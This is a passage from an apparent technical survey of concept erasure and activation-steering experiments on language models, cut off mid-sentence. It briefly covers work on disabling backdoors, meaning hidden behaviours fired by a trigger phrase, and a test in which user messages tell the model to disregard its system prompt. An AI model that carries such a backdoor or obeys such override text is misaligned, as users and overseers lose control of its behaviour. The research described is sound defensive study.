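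INLP needs extra rounds because a classifier uses whatever helps it predict, including features that merely correlate with the concept. As a result, INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the activation that have nothing to do with the concept, according to *LEACE*'s summary of *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022).

A small example shows how a probe can miss the concept and damage something else at the same time. Suppose the label for a network's main task agrees with the concept in 80% of inputs. One coordinate holds the concept (1 or −1) plus independent noise of variance 1, and the other holds the task label (1 or −1) exactly. A least-squares probe for the concept gives the two coordinates nearly equal weight, since the clean task label helps it see through the noise. These are the best linear correlations before and after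 removal:

| Edit | With the concept | With the task label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Project out the probe's weights | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Project out the difference in means | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Removing the probe's direction leaves the concept readable and costs more of the task label than removing the difference in means.

In August 2026, Jin, Dong and colleagues proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of INLP rounds needed to erase a concept can change even if the concept stays the same. Let S and N be independent normal variables, and let the concept be present when S is positive. If the activation is (S, N), one round of INLP removes the concept. If the activation is instead (S + N, N), the best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to get S. INLP then removes this difference and keeps the sum of the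 coordinates, S + 2N. The sum still explains about 13% of the label's variance, so INLP needs a second round. Deleting only the first coordinate would have removed the concept, because the remaining coordinate, N, carries no information about S.

Adjusting the weights of a network's next layer can undo such a change of coordinates, so two networks that behave identically can give different counts. Ordinary training procedures widen the gap. When Jin and colleagues stored an angle in two coordinates and trained probes on 4,000 examples, the original coordinates needed one round in all 20 runs, while a mixed version needed an average of 5.75 rounds, with a cap of eight.

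They found the same sensitivity in activations from V-JEPA2, a video model, where the concept was whether a hand touches an object. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. After ten rounds, new probes scored 0.665 on average with erasure in the original coordinates and 0.776 with erasure in remapped ones.

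Sampling error can also inflate the count, because a concept stored only once can appear to have spare copies if its direction is estimated poorly. In one simulation, a concept occupied one of 1,024 coordinates. After projecting out a difference in means estimated from 100 examples, new probes still reached an AUROC of 0.881. With 8,000 examples, this fell to 0.572.

A large number of INLP rounds is no longer good evidence that a network stores a concept more than once. Networks may still do so, but showing it requires experiments that switch off parts of the network. INLP's guardedness results still hold.

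### Part of speech: from one layer to every layer

*Amnesic Probing* tested whether a language model uses a concept, whereas experiments on word embeddings measure whether the concept is readable. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts words, and measured how the predictions changed. The results supported their warning that high probe accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the property.

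Deleting hundreds of dimensions might hurt a model regardless of what they encode, so the study compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. This control is sensible but weak, because INLP's directions can carry useful information that correlates with the concept, as in the example above, while random directions mostly carry a little information about many things. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Rozanova and colleagues that a real effect can be hard to see when the removed subspace is small relative to the activation and the random controls vary a lot.

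Belrose and colleagues reran the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, a more precise eraser. They used 18 word classes and edited one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a new probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class.

The two erasure methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Probes predict part of speech best at earlier layers. The LEACE result is easier to interpret because INLP deletes nearly half the activation, which could disrupt almost anything.

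Editing one layer isn't enough, because other layers can supply the concept again. Belrose and colleagues therefore used *concept scrubbing*, which applies their erasers, fitted in sequence, to the input of every transformer block. Earlier experimenters could not do this with INLP because its damage accumulates across layers until the model produces gibberish.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" reports scrubbing part-of-speech information from seven models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. For each family, the erasers were fitted on about 4 million tokens of text similar to its training data, and another 4 million were used to measure how well the edited models predicted text. Automatic tagging software labeled the parts of speech.

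One comparison method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), also equalises the class means but makes larger edits because it doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The other, a random control, projected out as many random directions as the concept occupied, drawing new ones for each batch. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from guessing each token by its overall frequency alone.

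| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

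*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Erasing this information at least doubled the loss in every model tested, while random erasure barely changed it, which shows that erasing a concept can change a model's behaviour.

It is less clear how much of the rise comes from losing part-of-speech information. Both erasers equalise the class means, yet in LLaMA 7B SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. At least 1.5 bits of SAL's effect must therefore come from something other than the missing linear signal. Belrose and colleagues make this point in general terms when they call SAL less surgical.

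LEACE also seems to damage more than the concept it targets. After it scrubbed part-of-speech information from the four Pythia models, three of them predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use those frequencies, so the edits must have broken something else. Perhaps the later layers received activations unlike any in training.

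The random control does not settle this, because it matches the number of directions erased but not the size of the edit. LLaMA 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 17 random directions hold on average 0.4% of an activation's squared length. Directions that separate nouns from verbs and punctuation probably hold far more.

### What nonlinear readers recover

*MANCE* (July 2026) measured, in 119 settings, how much of a concept nonlinear probes can still read after erasure. The 39 text settings combined 13 language models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with three concepts: gender in biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). The other 80 used CLIP, an image model, and 40 attributes of faces in the CelebA photo collection, such as whether the person is smiling.

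In each setting, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar erased the concept, trained a new network with one small hidden layer to detect it, and compared that network's accuracy with a majority guess. They also measured how much the erasure reduced accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender. The table covers the text settings in which control accuracy fell by at most 3 points. "At chance" means within half a point of a majority guess.

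| Eraser | Points above a majority guess | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE plus covariance step | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Adding the covariance step, which removes two more directions, cut LEACE's average leak by about half. This suggests that much of what nonlinear probes recover from language models lies in simple differences in variance. On the face attributes, LEACE and INLP left leaks of 4 to 7 points.

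Sycophancy was an exception because linear erasure already brought nonlinear probes close to chance, so the newer method did not improve on it. Gender was much harder to remove, in part because it correlates strongly with profession, the control concept.

MANCE trains a nonlinear probe, finds the change to each activation that would most disrupt the probe's predictions, and keeps only the part of that change along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. It repeats this in small steps and periodically trains a new probe. MANCE++ runs LEACE and the covariance step first. When profession prediction was allowed to lose up to 5 points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so in none.

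The method therefore removes far more than the linear results might have led people to think possible, and with little damage. But two details of the evaluation favor it. It trains against small neural networks and is tested against new ones, so a different kind of probe may recover more of the concept. And for methods that work in steps, the study chose the step with the least leakage using the same test data on which it reports results. The experiments also tested only whether the concept could be read from the erased activations. They did not put those activations back into the models to see what the models would write.

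### Readers who know the task label

*Null It Out* warned in 2020 that a classifier might still tell male from female nurses even if gender could not be predicted across the full set of biographies. It suggested training each round's classifier on a single profession.

The chest-tube experiment by He and colleagues (November 2026), which used 19,237 hospital X-rays, shows how large this kind of leak can be. Of the 1,423 X-rays that show a chest tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

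After LEACE was used to erase the tube from an image model's activations, an attacker who saw only new patients' activations could detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the diagnosis alone gives. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew that diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

Most of this leak is nonlinear. An attacker limited to logistic regression scored 0.606, down from 0.822. When He and colleagues removed sampling error by fitting the eraser to the same activations being attacked, logistic regression reached only 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. They proved that erasing a concept overall conflicts with erasing it within groups, but here that conflict accounts for a small part of what an attacker can learn.

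They repeated the test with 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA and four image models. After LEACE, linear attackers on new images scored between 0.54 and 0.55 overall, close to guessing, while nonlinear ones scored between 0.86 and 0.90. This looks much worse than the 4 to 7 points in *MANCE*, which used the same photo collection. The scoring probably explains some of the difference, because accuracy on a rare attribute can hardly rise above a majority guess even when an attacker ranks the images well.

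The loss in diagnostic performance after erasure also depended on the type of classifier. A linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a nonlinear classifier's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE had mostly hidden information from linear classifiers, whether they were used to recover the erased concept or to make a diagnosis.

Within-group differences can also change what a downstream system does. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to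 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

Retraining the last step did not break linear guardedness, but linear guardedness does not limit differences between women and men within a profession. The behavioural benefit of this erasure depended largely on not retraining that step.

### Negation in BERT

Part of speech is a broad concept that affects nearly every word, and Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts with more specific measures of behaviour. Billa (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a study mainly about how models change during further training. Billa used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT, one layer at a time, then used five tasks to test whether each erasure affected the abilities it should.

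Erasing negation with a single linear edit at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on a task that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. The edit changed behaviour even though later layers could in principle have compensated for it.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. Averaged over BERT's deeper layers, erasing negation *improved* performance on the same task. Billa suggests that the erasure removed similarities between sentences that had been misleading the ranking. Because the task involves ranking pairs, guessing should score about 50%, and BERT was not far above that before the erasure. The erasures affected the right abilities in eight of eleven checks, and this task was one of the three failures.

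In another failed check, BERT had to fill in "not" or "never" in simple sentences, and its score showed no drop after erasure. BERT could probably still produce the right word without the erased direction, either because it used other cues or because later layers recovered the information (an example of self-repair). Billa says instead that the task was too easy to show a drop, since BERT scored 96.3% before erasure, but that score had plenty of room to fall.

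With enough data to estimate the class means, a single closed-form edit reliably stops linear classifiers from detecting a concept in a layer of a frozen model. The effect on the model's behaviour is not as consistent. Erasing part of speech did little at most single layers of BERT but severely impaired larger models when applied throughout the network. Erasing negation hurt or helped the same task depending on the layer. Later layers learned to work with unedited activations, so an edit can change their output by removing the concept or by giving them unfamiliar input, and probe accuracy does not show which of these caused the change.

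## Steering experiments: how often adding a vector works

The gaps that erasure leaves show that erasing a concept is harder than steering only if steering does better when tested, and the evidence on steering is mixed. Adding a vector shifts the average output for many concepts, but it shifts the output the wrong way on a sizeable minority of inputs and has almost no effect for some concepts.

### Building and tuning a steering vector

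In 2023 Turner and colleagues steered language models by adding the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts. Later that year Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition (CAA). It became the standard recipe. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used it as follows:

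1. Write a question with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. Randomise which letter goes with which answer, so that the vector doesn't simply encode a letter.
2. Give the model the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and record the residual stream at that letter. Then do the same with the other letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and average over all questions. This gives the difference in means, v.
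4. While the model answers a new question, add λv to the residual stream at the same layer.

Researchers choose the layer and the strength λ by trial and error. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on a set of validation questions and settled on layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They then varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5. A small λ may have no visible effect, while a large one degrades the text. Braun (2026) lists this limitation alongside poor transfer to new prompts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

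### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early papers mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues looked at single inputs, on 40 datasets covering personality traits, attitudes to AI risk, truthfulness and sycophancy. Their measure was a difference of logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

"Steerability" is the slope of the best-fitting line when m is plotted against the steering strength λ. The measure is lenient, because a rise in m from −3 to −1 improves the score even though the model still picks the other answer. It also fits one line through negative and positive strengths, so it can't show whether increasing a behaviour is easier than reducing it.

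Even by this measure, steering was unreliable. In every dataset, slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs. Tan and colleagues called some behaviours unsteerable because their typical slope was so close to zero.

Part of the variation came from the letter of the target answer rather than the behaviour. The vector for one dataset about accepting correction worked better when the target answer was (B), and the vector for a dataset about self-awareness worked better when it was (A). Balancing the letters in the training questions did not remove this bias, which is in how strongly the model responds to the vector, not in which letter it prefers without steering.

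Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors extracted without those instructions usually still worked on the changed prompts, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a drawback when the goal is to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

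In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering is unreliable, using 36 similar datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. It tended to work better on datasets where the differences in training activations for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and where the training activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along v.

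The first property has a simple explanation. Suppose adopting the behaviour raises some coordinate by 3 for half the questions and lowers it by 1 for the other half. The average difference is +1, so adding it moves the second half the wrong way. No choice of λ works for both halves, because a negative λ moves the first half the wrong way instead. Braun's thesis concludes that a single fixed shift is too simple for behaviours that a model represents nonlinearly, although the same pattern would appear if one name covered several different behaviours.

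*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that across 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative activations had almost no correlation with steering success. This need not contradict the result from Braun and colleagues, who measured the gap between the two averages relative to the spread around them. When the spread is large, the two sets of activations can overlap heavily despite a large gap. Braun and colleagues also measured success by how far the logits moved, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* measured how strongly the steered responses expressed the trait, which also depends on how strongly the model expressed it before steering.

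Braun and colleagues also used seven styles of prompt to extract vectors for the same behaviour. The vectors steered about equally well, although their cosine similarities were between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pairs were nearly perpendicular. This fits the earlier algebra, in which v moves an output with weights w whenever w·v isn't zero. It also shows why a vector that steers is a poor guide to what an eraser must remove, since projecting out one of two nearly perpendicular vectors leaves most of the other in place.

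It is less clear whether results carry over between models. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets were steerable in Llama and Qwen, which suggests that steerability depends mostly on the behaviour being steered. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially between models.

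### AxBench: steering in open-ended text

Multiple-choice questions test one token, whereas *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering could make a model include a concept in a written response. It used 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of two Google Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

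A language model gave each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. For every steering vector, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others. Prompting and finetuning have no strength to choose, so they graded those methods only on the test instructions.

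They also measured how well each method could detect the concept in text. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
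| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

All the methods from ReFT-r1 down add a fixed vector and differ only in how they obtain it. ReFT-r1 trains the vector to detect the concept and to make responses with the concept more likely. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many parts, called features, only a few of which are active at once.

The grades are whole numbers, and a single zero makes the harmonic mean zero, so each response scores either 0 or at least 1. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at most 24% of the responses steered with the difference in means contained the concept, followed the instruction and made sense, all at least in part. For ReFT-r1, the share is at most 54%. With prompting, it is at least 45%, so the models could often write what the test asked for.

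Stronger steering made responses follow the instruction less well under every method. In the earlier layer of each model, increasing the strength made the concept appear more often up to a point, then less often.

In the result most relevant to erasure, the probe's direction detected concepts as well as the difference in means did but steered less than half as well. A probe's weights combine the concept's own direction with corrections for correlated noise, as in the INLP example, and there is no reason to expect that adding those corrections to an activation would produce the concept.

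### Adding a concept and suppressing it

A failed vector is weak evidence that no vector would work. AxBench's supervised steering vector, which was trained directly on example responses, came last, scoring 0.072 at layer 10 of the smaller model. Four months later, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained nearly the same kind of vector on the same objective, and it scored 0.663. Unlike in AxBench, they sampled a random steering strength at each training step and searched more widely for good training settings.

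Their own method, RePS, raised this to 0.756. It trains a vector w on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. With a positive multiple of w added, training makes the response with the concept more likely than the other. The reverse applies when training removes w's contribution from the activation h:

h′ = h − [max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²] w

This is directional ablation applied only to activations that point toward the concept, so RePS looks for one vector that can both add the concept and remove it.

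Wu and colleagues then tested the vectors in both directions. To test suppression, they rewrote the instructions to call for the concept, added a negative multiple of w, and reversed the concept grade so that a response without the concept scored 2. They compared this with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model to avoid the concept.

| Model and layer | Adding: vector | Adding: prompt | Suppressing: vector | Suppressing: prompt |
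|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | 0.756 | 0.698 | 1.205 | 1.397 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 0.606 | 0.731 | 0.929 | 1.396 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 0.892 | 1.075 | 1.100 | 1.447 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 0.624 | 1.072 | 0.834 | 1.431 |
| Gemma-3 12B, layer 22 | 1.230 | 1.486 | 1.035 | 1.297 |
| Gemma-3 27B, layer 24 | 1.269 | 1.547 | 1.031 | 1.258 |

Raw scores are higher for suppressing a concept than for adding one in the Gemma-2 models, and lower in the Gemma-3 models. This doesn't reliably show which task is easier, because the two scales have different starting points. A model that ignored the concept would get full marks for the concept on the suppression test and none on the addition test.

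Comparing each vector with prompting is fairer, though still rough. In the 27B model, the vector reached 82% of the prompt's score both when adding the concept and when suppressing it. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it reached 58% in both cases. In the 2B model, it did relatively worse at suppressing the concept (86%) than at adding it (108%) at layer 10, and the same was true at layer 20 (67% and 83%). These results give little support to the idea that reducing a concept in the output is much harder than adding it. They don't test whether the concept is still readable inside the model, because subtracting a fixed vector doesn't erase any information.

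Suppressing a concept with a vector also held up when users tried to undo it. Wu and colleagues took 20 concepts that a program could check for and wrote user messages telling the model to disregard its system prompt. On the 27B model, a system prompt forbidding the concept scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. On the 12B model, the scores were 0.427, 0.171 and 0.870. A user's message can't cancel the subtraction the way it can override a system prompt, although anyone who controls the model's code can switch the subtraction off.

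### Turning and lengthening an activation

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In the politeness example, adding 5v turns the blunt sentence at (4, −1) toward v and lengthens it from 4.1 to 7.6. The polite sentence at (5, 5) hardly turns but becomes 70% longer. In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects to find out which one steers the model.

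Let r be the activation's length, c its cosine with the unit vector v, and u the unit vector along everything else in the activation. Then

h = r(c·v + √(1 − c²)·u)

and an edit can choose a new cosine γ and a new length βr independently:

h′ = βr(γ·v + √(1 − γ²)·u)

With β = 1 this is a pure rotation. Ordinary addition leaves the part along u unchanged, so reaching the same γ lengthens the activation by a factor of √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). For an activation that starts perpendicular to v, that factor is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7, where the added vector is about as long as the original activation. A pure rotation to γ = 0.7 instead shrinks the part along u to 71% of its original size.

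Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes trained only on the length performed close to chance. The information about these concepts therefore lies in the direction of the activation.

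The length of the rotated activations affected text quality, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to ordinary text. At γ = 0.7, making these activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Ordinary addition, with α chosen for each token to reach the same γ, also damaged text quality much less than pure rotation did.

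Their explanation is that turning an activation strongly while keeping its length fixed leaves too little room for its other content. That probably explains why large pushes do damage in general, since the share left for other content falls as γ rises. It explains less convincingly why extra length helps. Models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so the next layer receives nearly the same input whatever β is. Extra length may instead help because later layers add their outputs to a longer vector, so their responses to an unfamiliar direction change it less.

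Restoring each token's original length after adding the same vector to all of them made little difference. A steering strength that looks safe on average can therefore still turn some tokens too far, even if their lengths are kept fixed. The experiments edited only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, so the best combination of angle and length could differ at other layers.

### Directions that later layers respond to

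Under the weak form of the asymmetry claim, steering should fail when nothing later in the network responds to the added direction. Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic tested a related idea in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (May 2026). They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both became active on the word "green" and both made green-related words more likely. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other changed nothing.

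The two features had different effects because they fed into different later features. The effective one fed into features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The other fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When Goel and colleagues asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

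They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer when inhibited, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. They scored the model's ranking from 0, when the right feature came first, to 1, when it came last, so guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding the words each feature directly promotes barely helped (0.446), while adding the feature's downstream connections instead lowered the score to 0.381. Opus scored 0.355 with all three.

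That is a modest improvement on ten examples, and the Anthropic team asks readers to treat the post as preliminary. The grass example shows more directly why one feature can steer the output when a similar one can't. It is also a case where removal worked. Two green features were active on the same word, and inhibiting one was enough to change the answer because the other didn't feed into the part of the network that names colours.

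For the same reason, the directions that the network writes may be good candidates for steering. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with these vectors without any training and found that they worked about as well as trained methods.

### Backdoors and false facts

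A direction that detects a behaviour can fail to control it. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Anthropic had earlier built a probe to detect backdoored models from the activations on a few simple questions. In *Ghost Hunt*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use a direction built from six of those questions to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They worried that someone who shares a modified model online could hide a backdoor in it.

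Steering along the probe's direction worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, which is a reason for caution about the earlier reliability studies too.

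Another informal post from 2026, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that the caracara, a falcon, is an owl. The author took the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence about the bird, added it at various strengths, and asked what type of bird a caracara is. The author also asked five short programming questions to check how much the steering damaged the models. The smaller models called the caracara an owl at strengths that left their programming mostly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

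The author repeated the test on the three smallest models with one question about geography and one about planets, and again found that the range of strengths that worked was narrower for larger models. In the comments, the author suggests that larger models spread the recall of a fact over more layers, with more redundancy, so one vector can't easily override it. If so, the redundancy that supposedly makes erasure hard can also make steering hard, as in the two-coordinate example with the high cutoff, where adding 1 to one copy wasn't enough to change the output.

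But one vector from a single pair of words is a weak attempt, and the author admits that poor technique may be part of the problem. By contrast, RePS reports higher scores for larger models. Its added vectors scored about 1.25 on the 12B and 27B models and between 0.6 and 0.9 on the smaller ones, although the larger models were newer and wrote longer responses to a smaller set of concepts. So large models aren't unsteerable in general. It may be harder to make a large model contradict a fact it has learned well than to make it mention a topic.

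In most of these experiments, steering counts as working if a tuned vector shifts a model's average behaviour without degrading its text too much. Steering meets this standard for many concepts in many models, even when a third of the inputs move the wrong way. That is not enough to support the strong form of the asymmetry claim, which is that steering works in general. The weak form requires only one effective way to steer the output, but finding it can take a lot of searching, and a probe that detects the concept accurately may not reveal it.

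## Adding and removing the same direction

Steering and erasure experiments usually use different concepts, models and measures of success, so comparing their results can't show which operation is harder. A more direct test is to add and ablate the same direction in the same model, on the same kind of prompt, and judge both by what the model writes.

### Sufficient, necessary, both or neither

Adding a direction tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether it is *necessary* for that behaviour. A direction can pass either test and fail the other. In the earlier example of the doubled variable h = (y, y), each coordinate is sufficient but not necessary when the output has the low cutoff. With the high cutoff, each is necessary, but adding 1 to it is not sufficient. If the output depends only on the first coordinate, the first is both necessary and sufficient,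 and the second is neither, even though a probe can read y from it perfectly.

The weak form of the asymmetry claim predicts that many directions in trained networks will be sufficient but not necessary. But an experiment can produce that pattern for other reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that ablation shows necessity only for the inputs tested, since another feature might compensate on different ones. Steering shows sufficiency only in the context tested, and it may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. Both edits can also create activations that never occur in ordinary use.

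Experimenters therefore need controls, and the usual one is a random direction of the same length. A steering vector can outperform this control without being specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports on two models steered with vectors for simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions of equal length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, but three of the comparison directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored 0.18, so the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task if that had been the only control.

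The same study kept the task fixed but changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, so the vector was partly pushing the models toward a particular word. A vector like this can produce a behaviour without using the mechanism the model normally uses. Ablating the vector might then leave the behaviour intact, which would make removal look harder than steering even if the model had no backup copy of the concept.

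### Clarifying questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both tests on Llama-3.3-70B as part of a study of how six language models respond to pressure from users. The prompts were 100 ordinary requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama answered 58 and asked a clarifying question about the other 42. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

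Before Llama wrote anything, a probe on its activations could predict whether it would ask a question, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 (guessing scores 0.5). A probe on a much smaller model that had never produced these responses still reached 0.72, so the first probe is probably partly detecting how ambiguous the request is.

For steering, Jalal-Kamali took the difference in means at layer 40 of 80, using half the prompts, and scaled it to length 1. Adding a multiple α of this vector at layer 40 changed how often Llama asked a question on the 50 other prompts:

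| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The 0% to 86% effect in the study's summary covers the whole range of α. Adding the vector raised the rate from 40% to 86%. The largest change was about as long as the activation itself (median length 12.1 at that layer), but the responses stayed fluent.

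For ablation, Jalal-Kamali projected the same layer-40 direction out of the activations at all 80 layers, so that no later layer could restore it. Jalal-Kamali ran the experiment twice, swapping the halves of the prompts the second time. The table gives the number of clarifying questions in 50 responses.

| | No edit | Direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 21 | 9 | 19 |
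| Second run | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first run, 14 responses stopped asking a question and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. The random ablation was strong enough to change the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, while ablating the fitted direction changed the wording of all of them.

Ablating the direction left 14 of the 44 clarifying questions, removing 57% in one run and 78% in the other, so the direction is not fully necessary. Adding it closed 77% of the gap between 40% and 100%, so it is not fully sufficient either. On this measure, adding the direction was not clearly easier than removing it.

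Sampling error could explain many of the surviving questions, so they need not come from a second representation of the behaviour. The directions fitted on the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.82. If their errors are independent, each is about 25 degrees from the direction they both estimate, because the cosine of that angle is the square root of 0.82. Projecting out a direction that is 25 degrees off leaves 42% of the difference in means.

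Subtracting 12v at a single layer stopped every clarifying question, but ablation at 80 layers did not. A fixed subtraction can push an activation's component along v well past the values it takes on prompts that Llama answers directly, while ablation only sets that component to zero. As in the politeness example, subtraction erases less information than ablation but had a larger effect on behaviour.

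### Removing directions from the vector or from the network

Two steering vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still depend on the same later computation. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested for this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured risk-taking by the models' answers to two questionnaires and their choices in two games, where each further card or balloon pump risks losing the winnings.

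The steering vectors came from four kinds of material: instructions to take risks in the game, the model's own choices in it, descriptions of risk-taking people, and broad personality profiles. Vectors from the model's own choices changed its play in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but had weak and inconsistent effects on its questionnaire answers. Vectors from the descriptions and personality profiles changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations, but changed the play in none of 40. So adding a direction can make a model report that it takes risks without changing how it plays.

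Kocielnik and colleagues then removed the directions of one family of vectors while steering with another. They did this in two ways, with the same formula:

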